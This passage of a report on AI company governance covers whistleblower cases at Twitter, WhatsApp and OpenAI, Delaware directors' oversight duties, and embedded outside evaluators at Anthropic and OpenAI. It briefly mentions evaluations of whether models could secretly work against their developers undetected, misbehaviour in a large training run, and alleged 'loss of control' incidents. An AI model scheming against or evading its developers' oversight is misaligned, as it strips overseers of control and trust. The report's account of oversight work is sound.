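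None of the three gave a full public explanation, so it would be wrong to treat their departures as a protest against a particular decision. But the case shows a limit of any reporting line. After the takeover, Twitter's chief executive was also its only board member, so a compliance officer could not have bypassed him by going to the board.

The staff who remained at Twitter may have done more than a reporting line to the board could have. In 2024 the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, told Congress that Musk had ordered staff to give outside writers full access to Twitter's systems, and that security employees had arranged safer access instead. The employees prevented a possible breach without a director's backing because they controlled the systems.

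### WhatsApp: a complaint to Mark Zuckerberg

Attaullah Baig, who describes himself as WhatsApp's former head of security, filed his *Complaint for Violations of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2025) on 8 September 2025. The defendants include Mark Zuckerberg, WhatsApp's head Will Cathcart, and Meta, which owns WhatsApp. Baig alleged that WhatsApp had serious security failings that may have violated the 2020 FTC order, and that his superiors punished him for pointing them out.

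By the executive's account in Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025), Meta dismissed him in February 2025, less than two months after he told Zuckerberg that he had gone to the SEC and a month after he told the company that he had filed a retaliation complaint with the Department of Labor. Meta said it dismissed him for poor performance and that he was making distorted claims about its work.

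Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the suit on 23 March 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026), she found that Baig had not sufficiently alleged that he reported violations of SEC rules, and had not set out the elements of securities fraud or wire fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report such violations. Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* adds that his cybersecurity complaints did not relate to internal accounting controls.

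The judge dismissed Baig's case without prejudice, so he may try again. Daily Journal's *Former WhatsApp cybersecurity chief's whistleblower suit dismissed* (2026) reports that he failed to show that the law protected what he did. The judge did not decide whether WhatsApp was insecure or why Meta fired him. As of June 2026, Law360 listed no later development.

A report that a model helps people make pathogens has even less to do with accounting controls than a report about WhatsApp's security. An AI employee outside California could therefore be right about the danger, prove that the company dismissed her for reporting it, and still lose under this law. In California, SB 53 protects employees who report such a danger, but only if they qualify as covered.

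Baig reached a director, since Zuckerberg chairs Meta's board, but Zuckerberg also runs the company, so telling him did not take the complaint outside management. Meta also had an independent privacy committee, required by the FTC, whose members Zuckerberg cannot easily remove. It is not known whether Baig approached the committee or had an established way to do so. It would be sensible to send any complaint about compliance with the FTC order to that committee automatically, whoever receives it first.

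### OpenAI: exit agreements and a memo to directors

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance, refused to sign even though his equity made up most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause, though Vox found his signature on company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned equity. It released former staff from the promise not to criticise it and let Kokotajlo keep his equity.

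The agreements could have cut off one of a board's best sources of information, because former employees can describe problems that current staff are afraid to mention. It is not known whether the directors had seen the terms. A board committee that held its own exit interviews with safety staff would probably have learned of the terms fairly soon.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and other current and former AI employees published an open letter that asked companies for a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with their boards, with regulators and with an independent organisation. OpenAI replied that it already held regular question-and-answer sessions with the board and had an anonymous hotline, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* (2024). OpenAI's answer met only part of the request, because it is hard to accuse an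 executive in a session attended by colleagues.

The following month, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements violated federal law. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), which relies on *The Washington Post*, reports their claim that the agreements could have penalised staff for raising concerns with federal regulators and made them give up their right to whistleblower awards. OpenAI replied that its policy protected such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit process. It is not publicly known whether the SEC took any action.

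In another episode at OpenAI, a researcher took a security concern directly to board members. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was on a team that worked on controlling future AI systems, wrote an internal memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop the theft of its most important secrets. After a security incident, he sent the memo to some of the directors. He said in a June 2024 interview that the human resources department then gave him a formal warning for doing so, and that when OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, he was told the memo was a major reason. OpenAI said it dismissed him for leaking information. He says he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers. OpenAI told *The New York Times* that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

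Aschenbrenner used a direct line to the directors, and they received his message unaltered. Zatko could not claim the same. It is not known whether the directors acted on Aschenbrenner's memo or learned about the warning. If his account is right, the direct line delivered the information but did not protect him. The simplest protection would be for staff to tell a director immediately if a manager disciplines them after such a message, and to require the board committee's approval before dismissing anyone who has written to it within, say, the past year. Managers could still dismiss a poor performer, but they would have to explain why to the people who received the complaint.

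OpenAI's exit terms have improved since 2024. The company told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its confidentiality clauses allow reports inside the company and to regulators, and that its agreements do not bar employees from criticising the company unless the company also promises not to criticise them. This exception matters to directors because a company is most likely to offer such a deal to a senior person who leaves after a dispute. A board committee could ask to see each safety employee's agreement and speak to the employee before they sign.

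## Who can act if the board does not?

If directors ignore a safety report, shareholders can sue them or vote against them, although founders control the votes at several AI companies. Outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have given access since September 2026 can publish some of their findings, but they cannot stop a launch.

### The duty of oversight

OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet are Delaware corporations, so Delaware's courts decide what their directors owe shareholders. In 1996, Chancellor William Allen ruled in a case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. He explained when directors can be personally liable for wrongdoing in which they took no part, and the Delaware Supreme Court adopted his reasoning in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). A shareholder must prove one of two failures:

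- The directors made no real attempt to set up a system that would bring the risk to their attention.
- They had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring serious warnings.

Either way, the shareholder must also prove bad faith, which here means that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. Carelessness is not enough, and neither is a poor decision after a genuine discussion.

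*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) applied the test to product safety. Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received worrying reports about contamination, but the board minutes did not show that they had told the directors. The board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of the subject and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Blue Bell argued that it had followed government food rules and that managers briefed the board on operations. But the Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

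A Delaware judge reached a similar conclusion about Boeing in September 2021. Before the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and its audit committee focused on financial risks. After the first crash, according to the complaint, directors accepted management's assurances and treated the accident largely as a public relations problem. The judge let the suit continue on both grounds. Boeing's directors settled that November for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to appoint an ombudsperson.

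A court could easily regard model safety as equally central to a frontier developer. But OpenAI and Anthropic have board committees for safety, so a shareholder would probably have to argue that the directors ignored warnings. That is harder to prove than that they had no oversight system at all.

The *McDonald's* ruling of January 2023 extended the duty to officers, the senior executives below the board. Shareholders had accused the company's global head of human resources of ignoring signs of sexual harassment. The court held that officers must monitor their own areas and pass serious warnings upward, which is the nearest thing in Delaware law to a personal duty to use the reporting line. In the pathogen example, the product head could be liable if he is an officer and knowingly hides the 94 per cent result from the board.

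### Why these suits rarely succeed

Allen called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. The main obstacle is proving bad faith, since few directors leave evidence that they knew they were neglecting their duty. The claim also belongs to the company, so a shareholder must usually either ask the board to sue or show that too many directors are compromised for the board to decide fairly whether to sue.

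Courts are also reluctant to punish directors for misjudging a risk when the company has not broken the law. In 2020, hackers used the software company SolarWinds to reach thousands of its customers. Shareholders sued the directors, alleging that the committee responsible for cybersecurity had not reported to the full board on it for about two years. The court dismissed the suit in 2022. It thought the reporting was poor, but found neither a broken law nor bad faith.

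Most AI safety rules began as voluntary promises, so the SolarWinds decision would have protected many AI directors. California's SB 53 now makes a large developer's published framework binding, so directors who knowingly let the company break it would be easier to sue. Directors who approved a dangerous launch under a vague framework would probably still be protected.

A successful suit would compensate the company for its losses but pay nothing to people a model had harmed. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh the public interest, but under Delaware law only shareholders can enforce that duty. Those who sue must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million worth at a large listed company.

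### The risk of putting a warning in writing

A written report to a committee makes it harder for directors to deny that they knew about a problem. At the drug company Clovis Oncology, directors received reports suggesting that managers were calculating a cancer drug's success rate in a way that broke the trial's rules. In 2019, a Delaware court allowed a suit to proceed, partly because of the contents of those reports. The invented audit in which a product team removed 110 failed requests from a safety test would put directors in a similar position.

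Since Delaware changed its law in March 2025, shareholders who want to inspect a company's records before suing can usually get only formal documents, such as minutes and the papers that directors received for their decisions. Emails and chat messages are mostly out of reach at that stage. An evaluator's report to a safety committee could therefore become a shareholder's best evidence, while the evaluator's message to the product head might stay hidden unless the suit went further.

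This gives a company's lawyers a reason to recommend oral briefings, softer wording or fewer reports. Peiter Zatko alleged that Twitter's executives had him brief the board orally, but their reason may not have been concern about lawsuits.

Directors would be poorly advised to avoid written reports, though. In the Blue Bell and Boeing cases, the lack of safety discussions in the board's records helped the shareholders. A record of what directors did about a warning protects them better. Five weeks after the *McDonald's* ruling on officers, the same court dismissed the claims against the company's directors because they had responded to the reports of harassment.

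A committee that read the 94 per cent result, postponed Friday's launch and recorded its reasons would be very hard to sue. One that approved the launch after asking for expert advice would also have a reasonable defence. The worst choice would be to read the report and not discuss it, so a committee should record a response to every serious finding it receives.

### The Meta privacy settlement

One large technology case reached trial. Shareholders, including California's teachers' pension fund, sued Mark Zuckerberg and other current and former directors and executives of Meta. They alleged that the defendants had let the company violate its 2012 privacy settlement with the FTC, and had later overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. They wanted the defendants to repay Meta more than $8 billion in fines and other costs. The defendants denied wrongdoing.

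The trial opened in July 2025, seven years after the litigation began, and the two sides settled on the second day, before Zuckerberg testified. Under the terms, made public that November, Meta would receive $190 million, about 2.4 per cent of what the shareholders had sought. Insurance often covers such settlements, so directors may lose little of their own money.

The Meta settlement gives other boards a weak incentive to act. The payment is large for this kind of suit, and few directors would want to spend years answering lawyers' questions. But the court never decided whether Meta's directors had breached their duty, and the public did not hear Zuckerberg explain which warnings had reached him. In Alphabet's case, shareholders settled in exchange for a new board committee, which could do more for employees who have something to report than a payment made years later.

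### When the founder elects the directors

Shareholders can normally replace directors who ignore a serious risk. At Meta and Alphabet, however, the founders control most of the votes, so other shareholders cannot replace directors without the founders' support. Anthropic's founders also hold a large block of votes, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some directors without needing those votes.

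A director who meets the formal tests of independence may still owe a founder a great deal. In *Marchand*, the court doubted that one Blue Bell director could fairly decide whether to sue the chief executive, because he owed his career to the chief executive's family, which had also helped raise money to name a college building after him. Ties like these are probably common on the boards of founder-led companies, where directors are often early investors or old colleagues.

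An outvoted director can resign. If a director of a company listed in the United States resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, and executives know this, the company must disclose the disagreement within four business days and publish any letter the director wrote about it. These rules now apply to Anthropic. The disclosure would alert investors and regulators, but each director can do this only once, and the founder can help choose the replacement.

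For this reason, founder-led companies need people outside the company who can act. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce their agreements with OpenAI, and California sued the company in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He blamed a culture that put growth and speed before safety. These are allegations, but the case could force OpenAI to disclose what its Safety and Security Committee knew about the incidents, which the company has not done voluntarily.

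### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for weeks or months, whereas most earlier outside testers received a finished model shortly before release.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess. The objection is sound because a critical report could cost Accenture far more than the evaluation fee.

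The arrangement with METR, a nonprofit, is more independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced it on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) says employees may otherwise talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

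Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over publication, so the evaluators seem to have gained something by negotiating.

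METR's earlier work shows why publication rights matter. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for gpt-oss, it had to send its post to the company for approval. In a review published in May, METR (2026) concluded that the AI research section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. One weakness was a staff survey with a small sample and vague questions. Published criticism is more useful to directors than a private note to the managers who wrote the report, because those managers cannot later claim the reviewers were satisfied.

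Anthropic compared the scheme with bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison overstates the scheme's independence, since those examiners work for the regulator and a bank cannot send them away.

### OpenAI's narrower terms

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations. The table compares the known terms at both companies. A dash means the term is unclear.

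| Evaluator | Subject | Length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | – | No approval needed, but narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | – | Anthropic must approve |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Model evaluations, attempts to break safeguards, models' behaviour | – | More limited than METR's |
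| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' inner workings during training | – | Lessons from the work |

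In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the work and the choice of partners but concludes that the terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is what a board committee most needs an outsider to check.

The restrictions on staff contact are the most troubling. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo's team may interview. If anyone else approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An OpenAI evaluator with an unwelcome result therefore could not discuss it with Apollo's team without OpenAI knowing. The team also cannot read the company's internal Slack messages.

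Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. These protections are meaningful, but they depend on an employee having spoken to Apollo.

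OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, and that assessors can ask to meet other employees. It expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. OpenAI has some reason to be cautious, because outsiders who see training methods could leak valuable secrets. But Anthropic has similar secrets to protect and gave METR broader access a month earlier.

Recent dismissals may also make OpenAI's staff more cautious. In October the company fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva, reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, an employee on the approved list now has reason to say less,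 and could reasonably ask for a written promise of protection before any interview.

### Who receives the findings and who can end the access

Under the White House Accord, an independent board committee is supposed to receive the outside auditors' reports. OpenAI says its assessments support its commitments under the Accord, so its Safety and Security Committee should get the findings directly. But no embedded evaluator at either company has been shown to report to directors. Goodfire's work, for example, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Evaluators who answer mainly to managers could lack the independence that companies hired them to provide.

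In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. A committee should still receive the finding immediately, because it may need to stop a launch while engineers fix the problem.

Anthropic and OpenAI can limit outside evaluators' access or do without them, according to the Associated Press, and neither company is known to need a board committee's consent. Meta's privacy order is stronger because management cannot remove the outside assessor unless the independent directors agree. Anthropic and OpenAI could adopt that clause without waiting for a law, and could also give evaluators the right to publish their reasons if an engagement ends early.

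Embedded evaluators have so far produced little that directors could act on. SecureBio published a pilot review before the new scheme began, but METR's team at Anthropic has been in place only since October, and OpenAI's four projects started in November. METR and another nonprofit also investigated the Hugging Face break-in, but their researchers spent only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. With so few people, evaluators may miss problems even when a company gives them everything they ask for.

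### The US government's testing centre

A government tester should be harder for a company to dismiss. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) tests advanced models, but it has had trouble staying independent of the White House.

In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order. The centre continued to test models for the government, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, but outsiders could no longer see whether it found anything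 worrying.

On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. On 8 November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that White House officials had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. The report cited two anonymous former officials.

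La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* describes critics' fear that the White House could change or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that closer contact with the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had set up his Super Intelligence Force, commissioned a report on AI risks, and would ensure "continued U.S. leadership on SI for the benefit of the American people".

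The two views are compatible. A safety officer who moves into the chief executive's office also gains influence and loses some independence. The informality seems hardest to defend, because an unwritten reporting line leaves no record of who saw a finding first or asked for a change. The published evidence does not show that anyone has altered a test result, but nobody outside the government could tell while the centre's reports are on hold.

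The centre is also weak because no company has to follow its advice and its budget is $10 million a year. A bill in Congress would establish the centre in law and provide $20 million, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks it will need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Money alone would not have kept the director in his job or the reports public. Congress could also give the director a fixed term, allow removal only for cause, and set a deadline for publishing each assessment with secret material removed.
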